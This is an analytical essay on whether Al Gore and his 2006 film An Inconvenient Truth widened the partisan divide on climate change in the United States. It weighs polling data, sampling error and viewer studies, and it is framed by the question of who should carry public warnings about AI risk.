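# Did Al Gore and An Inconvenient Truth make climate change partisan, and what would that mean for AI risk?

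## Who was Al Gore to American voters, and what is the claim about his film?

Al Gore is an American Democratic politician who served as vice president from 1993 to 2001 and narrowly lost the 2000 presidential election to the Republican George W. Bush. *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) is a documentary about the lecture on global warming that he gave around the world after that defeat, and it made him the best-known American voice on climate change. Over roughly the same years, Democrats grew more worried about the climate and Republicans more doubtful, and people have argued since about whether Gore contributed to the split. The answer matters to people who publicly warn about AI risk, because they also have to decide who should deliver their message.

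Gore entered the House of Representatives for Tennessee in 1977 and the Senate in 1985. He had learned about global warming as a student at Harvard from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to measure carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. When the Reagan administration cut a new centre for climate research, Gore led House hearings against the cuts and some were reversed, according to *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* by AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies the future of AI. His book *Earth in the Balance* became a bestseller in 1992, the year Bill Clinton chose him as running mate.

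As vice president, Gore mostly lost on climate policy. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a broad tax on energy but had to settle for a much weaker one on gasoline. In 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on greenhouse gas emissions, the Senate passed a resolution, 95 to 0, opposing any treaty that bound rich countries but exempted developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the talks, and the resulting treaty included that exemption. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate.

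Gore ran for president in 2000 partly on a pledge to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, though according to several sources cited by AI Impacts, the environment was not a major issue in the race. He won more votes than Bush nationwide but lost the presidency after five weeks of recounts and lawsuits over Florida. He then went back to a slide show he had first given with flip charts in 1989, and by his own estimate he had presented it more than a thousand times by the time the film came out.

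Gore was fairly popular as vice president. *Americans Not Warming to Al Gore*, a report by Joseph Carroll for the polling firm Gallup, gives him an average favourable rating of 56% from 1992 to 2001, with a low of 46% in early December 2000, while he was contesting the election result. From the spring of 2002 the country was evenly divided on him, along party lines. In September 2002, according to Gallup's *Gore Departure Opens Door for a Democratic Scramble*, 76% of Democrats viewed him favourably and 17% unfavourably, compared with 15% and 79% of Republicans.

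So Republicans disliked Gore long before the film, and it does not seem to have changed their opinion of him. A month after its release, Carroll found that 19% of Republicans viewed him favourably, against 69% of Democrats. In February 2007 Gallup found that 25% of Republicans viewed him favourably and 72% unfavourably, and by August his net rating among them (favourable minus unfavourable) was −58. Each poll reached about a thousand adults, only some of them Republicans, so the small changes between polls mean little.

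In February 2007, Barack Obama, another Democrat with presidential ambitions, had a net favourability of +10 among Republicans in polls. By August, well into his campaign, it had fallen to −25, still far better than Gore's. Being a Democrat was not by itself enough to put Republicans off. Gore also had a history with them, including a bitter election that many of them remembered as an attempt to overturn their victory.

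### The film and what it asked of people

*An Inconvenient Truth* opened in American cinemas on 24 May 2006. It cost about $1.5 million and earned nearly $50 million worldwide, a very large sum for a documentary. It won two Academy Awards, for best documentary feature and best original song. In October 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (2007) called him "probably the single individual who has done most" to spread understanding of the measures the world needed to adopt.

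Most of the 97 minutes of An Inconvenient Truth show Gore giving his lecture to a small audience in Los Angeles, in front of a 70-foot digital screen. He shows the rise in carbon dioxide since scientists began measuring it at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, ice-core records that go back 650,000 years, and old and recent photographs of glaciers. He warns that the collapse of a major ice sheet in Greenland or West Antarctica could raise the seas by about 20 feet and drive 100 million people from their homes.

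Gore's requests at the end are mild by comparison. He asks viewers to cut their own emissions through what they buy and drive, and the closing credits suggest recycling, getting a hybrid car if they can, speaking up in their community and telling everyone they know to see the film. He appeals to political will in general terms but asks for hardly any legislation. Joe Romm, who wrote the blog Climate Progress and defends the film, calls it in his account of the research on public opinion mostly a science documentary with virtually no politics in it. Michael Shellenberger and Ted Nordhaus, who founded the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank critical of the mainstream movement, disagree. In the institute's *How “An Inconvenient Truth” Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014), they point to the film's "highly loaded language", such as the comparison of Hurricane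 Katrina to a "nature walk through the Book of Revelations", and to its claim that Americans would have to change the way they live.

A fair amount of the film is about Gore himself. The director, Davis Guggenheim, thought a lecture would be dull on screen without someone to follow, and told him, "You've got to be that character." So the film alternates his slides with scenes about the family farm, his sister's death from lung cancer, the car accident that nearly killed his young son, and his defeat in 2000, which he describes as a hard blow that made his mission clear to him. He introduces himself to the audience as the man who "used to be the next president of the United States." It is a good joke, but it also reminds Republicans in the audience that he was the Democratic candidate.

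Gore maintained that climate change was not a partisan issue. In the film he says that global warming is much more a moral issue than a political one, and when he won the Nobel Prize he called the crisis "a moral and spiritual challenge to all of humanity" (WBFO, *Gore, U.N. Panel Awarded Nobel Peace Prize*, 2007). A central question in the dispute is whether a former presidential nominee can take an issue out of politics by saying so.

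### How a speaker's party could matter

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of Democrats and the share of Republicans who give a certain answer in a poll. In Carroll's June 2006 figures on opinions of Gore, 69% and 19%, the gap is 50 points. Polarization means that this gap widens over time. Brulle and Jenkins write in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* that public worry grew during 2006 and early 2007. The gap does not measure average opinion, so worry can rise across the whole country while the gap widens, if Democrats' worry rises faster than Republicans'.

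A messenger effect occurs when people respond differently to the same message depending on who delivers it. If two groups of Republicans read the same paragraph on rising seas, one with Gore's name under it and the other with a retired admiral's, any difference in how far they believe it is a messenger effect. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher on public opinion, asked in comments to Romm whether what counted was the film's science or the fact that a politician was presenting it, and said researchers could test this.

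Political scientists explain such effects mostly through elite cues, signals of where a politician or party stands that voters use as a shortcut to their own view. An in-group cue comes from the voter's own party, as when a Republican learned that Senator John McCain was co-sponsoring a bill to cap emissions. An out-group cue comes from the opposing party, as when the same Republican saw Gore on the news calling for action. People may ignore an out-group cue, or they may move away from the position it signals, a reaction called backlash. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied decades of climate coverage, write in The Conversation that backlash is plausible here because Republicans and Democrats increasingly dislike each other as people, apart from policy, which researchers call affective polarization.

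*A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seem to divide by party on the environment only as they pick up information and learn where political elites stand. Gore was one of the most recognisable politicians in the country. Only 6% of Republicans had no opinion of him in 2002, so nearly all of them could tell which side a message from him came from.

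### Three claims that often pass for one

People who say that Gore made climate change partisan can mean at least three things: that he started the split, that he and the film widened an existing split, or that he was a convenient target and the split would have looked much the same without him. Each implies a different answer to what would have happened if Gore had not been the public face of the issue, and evidence that supports one may not help in judging another.

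If Gore started the split, the parties would have stayed close together without him. The newspaper columnist David Brooks came near to this claim in October 2012. The blog post *How Al Gore Destroyed Climate Change Policy* (2012) summarises his column as saying that both parties supported climate policy until the documentary came out, and that Republicans' hatred of Gore then undid the agreement. Polls can test fairly directly whether Gore started the split. If he did, the gap between the parties should be small and steady until he takes up the cause, then widen. AI Impacts dates the beginning of substantial partisanship among the public to the Kyoto debate of 1997, nine years before the film. If that is right, the film cannot have started the split.

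This does not quite rule out Gore himself as a cause, though. He was at the Kyoto climate talks, and AI Impacts calls him the key figure in the alliance that environmentalists and climate scientists formed with Democrats in Congress in the 1980s. It also says that environmentalists never seriously looked for a Republican of similar stature to work with. The claim that Gore made climate change partisan is therefore separate from the claim that his film did, and it needs evidence from the 1980s and 1990s, when far fewer pollsters were asking about the issue. Adam Corner, a British specialist in climate communication, writes in an article that Climate Outreach (2017) republished that it would be "going too far" to say that Gore's association with the issue caused the polarization.

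Most of the serious participants argue about whether Gore widened the split, meaning that without him the gap would have been smaller or grown more slowly. Shellenberger and Nordhaus think he did widen it. They cite Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale, who says that for every person the film engaged, at least one other turned away because they already disliked Gore. Merkley and Stecula say more cautiously that the film may have been a catalyst. The physicist Sean Carroll (2010), in *Is Al Gore Responsible for Destroying the Planet?*, credits the writer Randy Olson with the idea that the film did at least as much harm by politicizing the subject as it did good by informing people. Carroll calls Gore a big part of the explanation, allows that industry money also mattered, and does not blame Gore for speaking up. His main evidence is that the talk-show host Jay Leno made more jokes about Gore than about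 Sarah Palin in the first nine months of 2010. This is decent evidence that Gore was a common target of jokes, but it doesn't show what Leno's viewers thought about climate change.

On the other side, the sociologist Robert Brulle told Romm that his study of polls from 2002 to 2010 should "close down forever" the idea that Gore caused the polarization. Romm reports that Krosnick and the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap also see no support for that idea in the data. But Brulle's study used an index of how threatened the public as a whole felt, which is not well suited to measuring the gap between the two parties.

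Showing that Gore made climate change more partisan would require evidence that the partisan gap widened faster after the film's release in May 2006 than it had before, and that Gore caused the additional widening. Timing alone can't show this, because the IPCC published a major assessment in four parts in the year after the film, as Romm notes, and a presidential campaign was getting under way. Experiments that present the same words from different speakers would help explain the mechanism, but they can't measure the size of the effect nationwide.

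Another account treats Gore as a convenient target, holding that the forces that drove the parties apart were already at work and that without him opponents of climate policy would have attacked someone else. In Breslow's interview *Robert Brulle* (2012), Brulle traces the organised movement against climate action to the late 1980s, which gives this account some support. Corner's description of Gore as a "lightning rod" also fits, since a lightning rod attracts lightning but does not cause it. Further support would come from signs that politicians divided before voters did, that money and organisation were in place early, and that similar gaps opened on issues unconnected to Gore.

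Myron Ebell, who campaigned against climate regulation, said that Gore "was a wonderful target for our side", as quoted in Khan (2012), *How Al Gore Galvanized the Climate Change Movement*. People cite the remark as proof that Gore did damage and also as proof that he was incidental, and it fits either reading. But Ebell also called him the "perfect" leader for the other side because he was so divisive. If Ebell meant it, a less divisive leader would have been harder to attack, which counts a little against the idea that anyone else would have been as good a target.

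## How far apart were the parties before, during and after the film?

From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically only about ten points more likely than Republicans to want more government spending on environmental protection, according to Dunlap's 2008 Gallup essay *Climate-Change Views*. That gap began to widen in the late 1990s, while Gore was vice president.

A faint partisan split over global warming itself appeared in 1997. Jon Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed public attitudes in the months before and after that year's Kyoto agreement. As Guber describes their 2000 paper, opinion in the country as a whole hardly moved, but there was a hint of a partisan divide because people took their cues from politicians they trusted. The effect was strongest among people who had known little about global warming. So an argument between politicians could start to divide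 the public within months. However, the surveys can't separate Gore's influence from that of the rest of the Clinton administration, which was promoting the same treaty.

The parties were still very close in 1997, when Gallup found that 47% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. With independents counted under the party they lean towards, the figures are 48% and 52%.

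### The numbers

The table shows where the parties stood from then on. Gallup's figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), which counts independents who lean towards a party as part of it. Apart from Gallup's 2026 poll, the other polls are by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Pew's 2026 poll also counts leaners with their party, but its 2006 to 2008 polls and Gallup's 2026 poll treat independents as a separate group.

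Each cell gives the percentage of Democrats, then the percentage of Republicans, with the partisan gap in brackets. On whether warming is happening, Gallup asks if its effects have already begun and Pew asks if there is solid evidence that the earth is getting warmer. "Very concerned" means worrying "a great deal" (Gallup) or calling global warming "a very serious problem" (Pew). Because the wording differs, only figures from the same pollster are comparable. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

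| Poll and field date | Warming is happening | Humans are the main cause | Very concerned | Very concerned, all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 1997 | 52 / 48 (4) | – | – | – |
| Gallup, March 2001 | 61 / 49 (12) | 70 / 53 (17) | 45 / 23 (22) | 33 |
| Gallup, March 2004 | 57 / 42 (15) | – | 35 / 15 (20) | 26 |
| Gallup, March 2006 | 70 / 45 (25) | 69 / 44 (25) | 51 / 19 (32) | 36 |
| *Film opens, 24 May 2006* | | | | |
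| Pew, 14–19 June 2006 | 81 / 58 (23) | 54 / 24 (30) | 54 / 24 (30) | 41 |
| Pew, January 2007 | 86 / 62 (24) | – | – | 45 |
| Gallup, March 2007 | 70 / 46 (24) | 75 / 46 (29) | 58 / 24 (34) | 41 |
| Gallup, 6–9 March 2008 | 76 / 42 (34) | 72 / 40 (32) | 50 / 21 (29) | 37 |
| Pew, 23–27 April 2008 | 84 / 49 (35) | 58 / 27 (31) | 57 / 22 (35) | 44 |
| Gallup, March 2009 | 68 / 32 (36) | – | 46 / 15 (31) | 34 |
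| Gallup, March 2010 | 70 / 29 (41) | 68 / 31 (37) | 45 / 11 (34) | 28 |
| Gallup, March 2011 | 63 / 35 (28) | 70 / 34 (36) | 36 / 13 (23) | 25 |
| Gallup, March 2016 | 75 / 41 (34) | 84 / 43 (41) | 53 / 18 (35) | 37 |
| Gallup, 2–18 March 2026 | 82 / 28 (54) | 90 / 28 (62) | – / 6 | 44 |
| Pew, 16–22 March 2026 | – | 75 / 21 (54) | – | – |

Gallup runs its environment poll every March, so its 2006 poll came more than two months before the film opened. By then the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether warming had begun had grown from 12 points in 2001 to 25. The gap in worry had grown from 20 points to 32 in two years, mostly because Democrats became more worried (35% to 51%) while Republicans changed little (15% to 19%). So the film did not start the split on any question Gallup had been asking.

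The parties seem to have moved in the same direction during the film's first months. Pew Research Center's *Little Consensus on Global Warming*, based on a poll taken three weeks after the opening, found a 23-point gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether there was solid evidence of warming. By January 2007 Republicans had moved four points towards belief and Democrats five, leaving a gap of 24. In Gallup's March polls, worry also rose between 2006 and 2007, by five points among Republicans and seven among Democrats.

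Pew Research Center's *A Deeper Partisan Divide over Global Warming* (2008) then found that only 49% of Republicans saw solid evidence of warming, down 13 points in fifteen months, while Democrats had barely changed. The share of Republicans who called global warming a top priority for the president and Congress also fell, from 23% in 2007 to 12% in January 2008. This timing fits a gradual rise in hostility, as the attention and honours accumulated during 2007, better than an immediate reaction to Gore's role in the film. But Gallup found a much smaller fall on a similar question, from 46% of Republicans in March 2007 to 42% a year later.

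### Average opinion and the gap moved separately

The share of all Americans who told Gallup that they worried a great deal rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010. Between 2004 and 2007, the share rose 23 points among Democrats and nine among Republicans, so the gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 34. By 2010 it had fallen 13 points in each party, which left the gap at 34.

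The same polls also asked whether the effects of warming had already begun, and on this question the parties diverged. Between 2007 and 2010 the share of Americans who thought the effects had begun fell from 59% to 50%. Democrats were at 70% in both years, while Republicans dropped from 46% to 29%. So Democrats became less worried along with everyone else, but they didn't change their minds about the science. Guber reports that the share of Americans who told Pew there was solid evidence of warming also fell, from 77% to 59% between the film's release and 2010, mainly because Republicans had become more sceptical.

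### The argument over timing

In 2014 Shellenberger and Nordhaus argued that the gap had grown significantly in the two years after the film. Romm had long maintained that it jumped in 2009, too late for the film to be the cause. Both sides could cite *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011). It charted ten years of answers to Gallup's question on whether the effects of warming had begun, once by party and once by ideology (whether people call themselves liberal or conservative).

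The chart by party supports Shellenberger and Nordhaus. The gap was 24.7 points in 2006, 23.7 in 2007, 33.4 in 2008 and 36.5 in 2009, so most of the growth came before 2009. The chart by ideology supports Romm, with a gap of 31.5 points in 2006, 19.5 in 2007, 22.7 in 2008 and 39.0 in 2009. Romm reproduced the ideology chart in a 2012 post, *“Exciting” Public Opinion Study Debunks Claim Al Gore Polarized the Climate Debate*, and suggested that Gore's film and his later campaign had, if anything, reduced polarization for a while. The Breakthrough Institute piece objects that he chose the wrong chart, which is correct if the claim is about parties.

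His reading also depends heavily on one poll, from March 2006. The share of liberals who thought warming had begun was 65% in 2005, 75% in that poll and 65% again in 2007. That spike came before the film, and its end accounts for most of the temporary fall in polarization. Measured from 2005, the ideological gap was flat until 2008 (20.6 points, then 22.7). From 2001 to March 2006, it grew by about 14 points, almost exactly as much as the gap between the parties.

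In Gallup's data, the gap between the parties on human causes of global warming grew from 25 points in 2006 to 32 in 2008, not from 36 to 41 as Shellenberger and Nordhaus say. Their 41 is probably from the wrong question, since Dunlap's 2008 essay gives a 41-point gap on whether the news exaggerates global warming and a 31-point gap on human causes. The correct numbers help their case a little, because the gap grew by seven points instead of five.

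Their figure for worry depends on which answers they counted. They included everyone who worried "a great deal or a fair amount", and the gap between the parties grew from 24 points to 35. If we count only people who worried a great deal, as Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh do, the gap shrank from 32 points to 29. Both choices are honest, but someone who saw only one of them would misjudge how solid the result is.

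The cited Pew figures show the partisan gap rising from 26 to 31 points on human causes and from 30 to 35 on whether the problem is very serious. The second rise checks out. On human causes, Pew's own summary of the June 2006 poll gives 54% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans, a gap of 30 points, so the rise would be only one point. But Pew gives the same two percentages for the seriousness question, so one of the pairs may be a mistake.

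### How fast the gap grew

Using all six of Gallup's questions to compare how fast the partisan gap grew before and after the film is a better test than using either side's selection. Gallup asked all six in March of 2001, 2006, 2008, 2010 and 2016. The figures below show how many points the gap grew per year, calculated from the percentages that Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh report.

| Gallup question | 2001–2006 | 2006–2008 | 2008–2010 | 2010–2016 |
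|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects have already begun | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.5 | −1.2 |
| Humans are the main cause | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| News exaggerates the problem | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Most scientists believe it is occurring | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Serious threat in my lifetime | 1.8 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Worry a great deal | 2.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 2.2 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 0.1 |

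The average gap between the parties grew from 16 points in 2001 to 27 in March 2006, 30 in 2008 and 37 in 2010, then stayed there for six years. It grew more slowly in the two years after the film than in the five years before it. Growth sped up on two questions, whether warming has begun and whether humans cause it, and slowed on the other four. Romm is roughly right that the parties moved apart fastest between 2008 and 2010, though the chart he used exaggerates it. But he is wrong if he means that little happened earlier, because the gap had already grown by 14 points between 2001 and 2008.

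The gap has grown much wider since then. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats thought the news exaggerates climate change, while 68% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans expected it to pose a serious threat in their lifetimes. Only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about it, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded. Gallup doesn't give this year's figure for Democrats, but it has averaged 69% since 2017.

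Pew's latest poll, of 3,524 adults (Pew Research Center, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, 2026), found a similar gap of 54 points between the parties on human causes of climate change (National Center for Science Education, *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*, 2026). In the same poll, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more, and the gap on that question has never been below 51 points in the ten years Pew has asked it (Insurance Journal, *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026).

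Four of the six Gallup questions can be compared between 2008 and 2026 with independents kept separate. On those four, the average gap between the parties grew from 32 points in 2008 to 60 in 2026, or about 1.6 points a year. It had grown by about five points between March 2006 and March 2008. So even if the film caused all of that earlier growth, it would directly account for only a small part of today's gap. The film could have mattered more if dividing people early made it easier for later events to divide them further, but we can't tell from the polls whether that happened.

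### How much of this could be chance

Two samples polled on the same day would give slightly different answers. The usual size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for a share *p* of a group of *n* people. When *p* is 50% and *n* is 300, it is 2.9 points. The gap between two parties combines the errors of two such groups, so its standard error is 4.1 points. A change in that gap between two polls combines four errors, so its standard error is 5.8 points. The margin of error, the range that should contain the true change 95 times out of 100, is about twice that, or 11 points either way.

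The real samples were somewhat larger. Pew's poll of April 2008 reached 412 Republicans and 521 Democrats. Gallup interviewed between 1,000 and 1,060 people each year. Usually fewer than 100 of them were independents who leaned to neither party, which left about 450 people on each side, counting leaners. With those numbers, the margin for a change in the gap is about nine points. But pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds error. UPI (2026) reports that Gallup gives a margin of four points for its 1,000 interviews in 2026, where simple random sampling would give about three. Allowing for that brings the margin for a change in the gap back to 11 or 12 points.

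Sampling error could explain many of the changes cited in the argument over timing. Even if the true gap hadn't moved, two polls would differ by five points or more about one time in three. Pew's five-point increases are very weak evidence that the gap widened, and so is Gallup's seven-point increase on human causes. The increase of about nine points in the gap on whether warming has begun is borderline at best. Romm's supposed fall in polarization between 2006 and 2007 is 12 points, which is within the ideology chart's margin of error of 13 or 14 points. That margin is wider than the party chart's because the ideology chart is based on about a third fewer people. The 16-point jump in the ideological gap in 2009 is probably real.

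The gap between the parties on whether there is solid evidence of warming grew by 11 points in Pew's polls between January 2007 and April 2008. The margin of error for that change is only nine or ten points after weighting, because shares far from 50% have smaller errors. This assumes that the January poll reached similar numbers of each party. The widening is therefore likely to be real, though it is one of many possible comparisons, and a few will exceed their margins of error by luck.

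Pooling the polls gives a firmer answer about how the effect of party changed over the whole decade. McCright and Dunlap combined Gallup's polls from 2001 to 2010, which gave them 8,230 Republicans and Democrats, including independents who leaned toward either party, for the question of whether warming had begun. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a yes-or-no answer, and allowed the effect of party to grow or shrink each year. They controlled for ideology, education, age, income, religious attendance and other factors.

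The effect of party grew over the decade on all four questions they tested, and the results were statistically significant, which is clearer evidence of a trend than any two polls could give. Their estimates imply that a Democrat's odds of saying warming had begun were about 1.2 times those of an otherwise similar Republican in 2001, and about 4.6 times in 2010.

Pooling also lets us compare smaller groups. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh found that between 2001 and 2008, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think warming had begun, by 15 points among people without a college degree and 30 points among graduates. Between 2009 and 2016 the gaps were 29 and 45 points. The gap was wider among graduates in both periods, which suggests that the split isn't caused by Republicans lacking information. But it grew by about the same amount in both groups, so the growth wasn't confined to graduates,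 who were more likely to have seen a documentary about climate science.

McCright and Dunlap's test can't show when the parties began to diverge faster or slower, because it assumes that the effect of party grows by the same amount every year. It would produce a similar result whether or not the film had sped up the divergence. A rough way to look for a change is to fit a straight line to the party gaps from 2001 to March 2006, on whether warming had begun, and extend it. The gap had been growing by about 2.9 points a year, so the line reaches 27 points in 2007, 30 in 2008, 33 in 2009 and 35 in 2010. The actual gaps were 24, 33, 36 and 41.

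After 2007 the parties were therefore three to five points further apart than the old trend would have put them. On this estimate, everything after March 2006, including the film, the recession and Obama's election, added only those few points. The margin of error on a forecast like this is at least ten points, so the true excess in 2010 could be nothing or as much as 15 points. The forecast also assumes that the parties would have kept drifting apart at the same speed without the film. If the drift would otherwise have slowed, the film, or something else that happened after it, had a larger effect than estimated here.

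## What did the film do to the people it reached?

National polls can't separate the film's effect from that of everything else that happened after May 2006. Researchers who studied viewers, or the places where the film played, came closer to measuring its effect. They found that people came away more concerned and more willing to act, but much of this faded within months. They learned very little about Republicans, few of whom seem to have watched.

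### How many people saw it, and who they were

The film took about $24 million in American cinemas, according to Discover's *An Abrupt Change on Climate Change?*. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, divided that by the average 2006 ticket price of $6.55 to estimate 3.7 million viewers. The United States had about 300 million people, so roughly 1.2% of them saw the film in a cinema. The real share may be lower, because the film showed mostly in richer and more crowded places, where tickets tend to cost more, and some people probably went twice. At $8 a ticket, the audience would be 3 million, or 1% of the country.

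Many more people saw it at home. The DVD came out on 21 November 2006, and in April 2007 the market research company Nielsen surveyed 26,486 internet users in 47 countries. *Gore, Winfrey, Annan most influential on warming* (2007), Scoop's copy of Nielsen's press release, reports that 12% of respondents, and 17% of those in North America, said they had seen the film. If 17% of the roughly 225 million American adults had seen it, that would be about 38 million people, ten times the cinema audience. That is probably too high, because the North American figure includes Canadians, internet users in 2007 were younger and better educated than other people, and some respondents may have claimed to have seen a famous film they had only heard about. The true number is somewhere between 3 million and 38 million, and the survey doesn't narrow it much.

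In a 2014 interview quoted by the Breakthrough Institute, the Yale researcher Leiserowitz said that the film's viewers tended to be liberal Democrats with higher education, and women. He gave no percentages, but Jacobsen's data on where the film played fit his description of their politics and education. Cinemas were more likely to show it in counties that had voted for the Democrat in the 2004 presidential election. In the postal areas he studied within ten miles of a cinema showing the film, 38% of adults had a university degree, compared with 26% in those further away.

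### What watching it changed

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, ran two studies, one with moviegoers and one with students. Watching the film increased people's knowledge of the causes of global warming, their concern for the environment and their willingness to reduce their own emissions. But in the second study, willingness right after the film didn't necessarily lead to action a month later. People who answer questions just after an emotional film are partly reporting a mood, so the follow-up is more informative. The moviegoers had also chosen to see the film, so they are a poor guide to how sceptics would have reacted.

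The paper *An inconvenient truth?* reports a British experiment in which psychologists showed participants selected clips from the film. The psychologists were worried by an earlier study, which had found that better-informed people felt less responsible for global warming and less concerned about it, but couldn't show which caused which. According to a review of research on the film in The Conversation, the clips made people feel more empowered and more motivated to change how they lived. That counts against the idea that the film's information was itself off-putting, at least in Britain, where Gore was a foreign politician.

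Jacobsen studied whether the film led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments towards projects that reduce emissions. He obtained records of 12,902 offsets sold between March 2006 and March 2008 by a non-profit called Carbonfund, and a list of the 1,389 postal areas where a cinema had shown the film. He compared areas within ten miles of such a cinema with those further away. The nearer areas always bought more offsets, so he looked at whether the difference grew when the film arrived. This method, called differences-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as national news about the climate.

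In June and July 2006, when the film made 82% of its American ticket sales, offset purchases within five miles of the cinemas rose by about 50% relative to purchases elsewhere. Between five and ten miles away, the rise was about 26%, though that could be chance. By October the effect was close to zero. Most of these offsets covered one year, so buyers who stayed convinced should have bought again in the summer of 2007, and there is no sign that they did. Carbonfund didn't remind them that the year was up, which may partly explain this.

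The 50% rise amounts to only 182 extra offsets, worth about $16,000. The estimate is also imprecise. One of Jacobsen's main models gives a rise of 45%, with a margin of error from under 10% to over 80%. His rough extrapolation to every seller in the market is 117,000 tons of carbon dioxide, about what 5,500 American households emit in a year.

Jacobsen found that the effect seemed to be larger in conservative areas, by 3.5 percentage points for each five-point drop in the liberal share of the vote, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even a significant result wouldn't have shown that conservatives responded more, since the extra buyers in conservative areas could all have been liberals. Offset purchases are also a poor way to detect backlash, because someone who had never bought an offset and came to dislike the whole subject over Gore would still buy none. Jacobsen's study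 is therefore good evidence that the film influenced some people for a short time, but almost no evidence on whether it repelled others.

The Nielsen survey has the most favorable results. Of the people who said they had seen the film, 66% said it had changed their minds about global warming, 89% that it had made them more aware of the problem, and 74% that they had changed some of their habits. But these are self-reports, with no comparison group or earlier survey to check them against. Nolan's follow-up is a reason to doubt the 74% figure.

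Nielsen's 66% doesn't fit American polls if it means that viewers went from doubt to belief. Since 17% of North Americans had seen the film, about 11% of North Americans would have had to change their minds. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming?* (2007) found almost no such movement. Between March 2006 and March 2007, the share of Americans who thought that warming had already begun rose from 58% to 59%. The share who blamed human activity rose from 58% to 61%, which only returned it to its 2003 level, and the share who felt they understood global warming fairly or very well rose from 74% to 76%. Many of the viewers who told Nielsen that the film had changed their minds must have already believed in global warming and come to care about it more.

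Both Jacobsen and The Conversation mention a bigger jump in Pew's polls. The share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, while the film was playing. Jacobsen thinks it plausible that the film caused some of this rise. Only about 1% of the country had seen the film by then, so if it did move national opinion that summer, it must have done so mostly through publicity.

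Leiserowitz had already shown how to study a climate film properly. In 2004 he studied *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster movie about an abrupt new ice age. He surveyed Americans a week before it opened, three weeks after, and again four months later to check for lasting effects. He found that about 10% of Americans saw it, and that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, against 72% of non-viewers. The groups still differed after he allowed for demographic and political factors. But even if the film caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by only about one point. *An Inconvenient Truth* had a much smaller audience in cinemas.

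British viewers of another climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, reacted much like the people in the American studies. Howell surveyed them in three stages and found that their concern, motivation to act and sense that they could do something all rose, then fell back within 10 to 14 weeks. They also started out unusually worried and well informed, and had more contacts in organisations working on the issue than most people do. Some did change their behaviour, so the effect did not fade completely.

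### People who stayed away

In the same interview, Leiserowitz said that existing dislike of Gore put off at least as many people as the film engaged. His team calls the group most hostile to the idea of climate change the Dismissive. He added that many of them still think of Gore when they think of global warming, and disregard his message because they intensely dislike him.

Discover summarises a national survey from Obama's presidency in which 53% of Americans distrusted Gore as a source of information on global warming. Gore's figure was similar to those for other politicians: 49% distrusted Obama, and 65% distrusted Arnold Schwarzenegger and Sarah Palin, both Republicans. It also isn't broken down by party, and there is no earlier poll to compare it with, so it can't show that the film turned anybody against him or against climate science.

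Enough people disliked Gore that Leiserowitz could be right. In a June 2006 Gallup poll, 46% of independents and most Republicans viewed Gore unfavourably. That is many tens of millions of adults, more than any reasonable estimate of the film's audience.

But Leiserowitz describes people disregarding Gore's message, not moving away from it. If Republicans had ignored Gore while Democrats listened, the partisan gap would have grown because Democrats moved. That wouldn't explain why Republican belief fell after 2007, which would take a stronger reaction or some other cause.

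Republicans who watched the film probably could not have produced all of that fall. In January 2007, Pew found that 62% of Republicans believed there was solid evidence of warming. If Republicans were as likely as anyone else to see the film, then by Nielsen's generous figure 17% of them saw it. If every one of those viewers who believed there was solid evidence had stopped believing it, the share would have fallen by 17% of 62, or between 10 and 11 points. That is a rough upper limit, and the actual fall by April 2008 was 13 points.

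These assumptions are very generous, since Republicans were surely less likely to watch and the studies found that viewers became more concerned. Counting only cinema audiences, the limit is below one point. Gallup's smaller fall of four points, on whether warming had begun, is within the limit for all viewers, but the film would still have had to make well over a third of the believers among Republican viewers give up their belief. Polling error could shift all these figures by several points. Still, it is very hard to explain a visible change in Republican opinion by the film's effect on Republicans who saw it in cinemas or at home.

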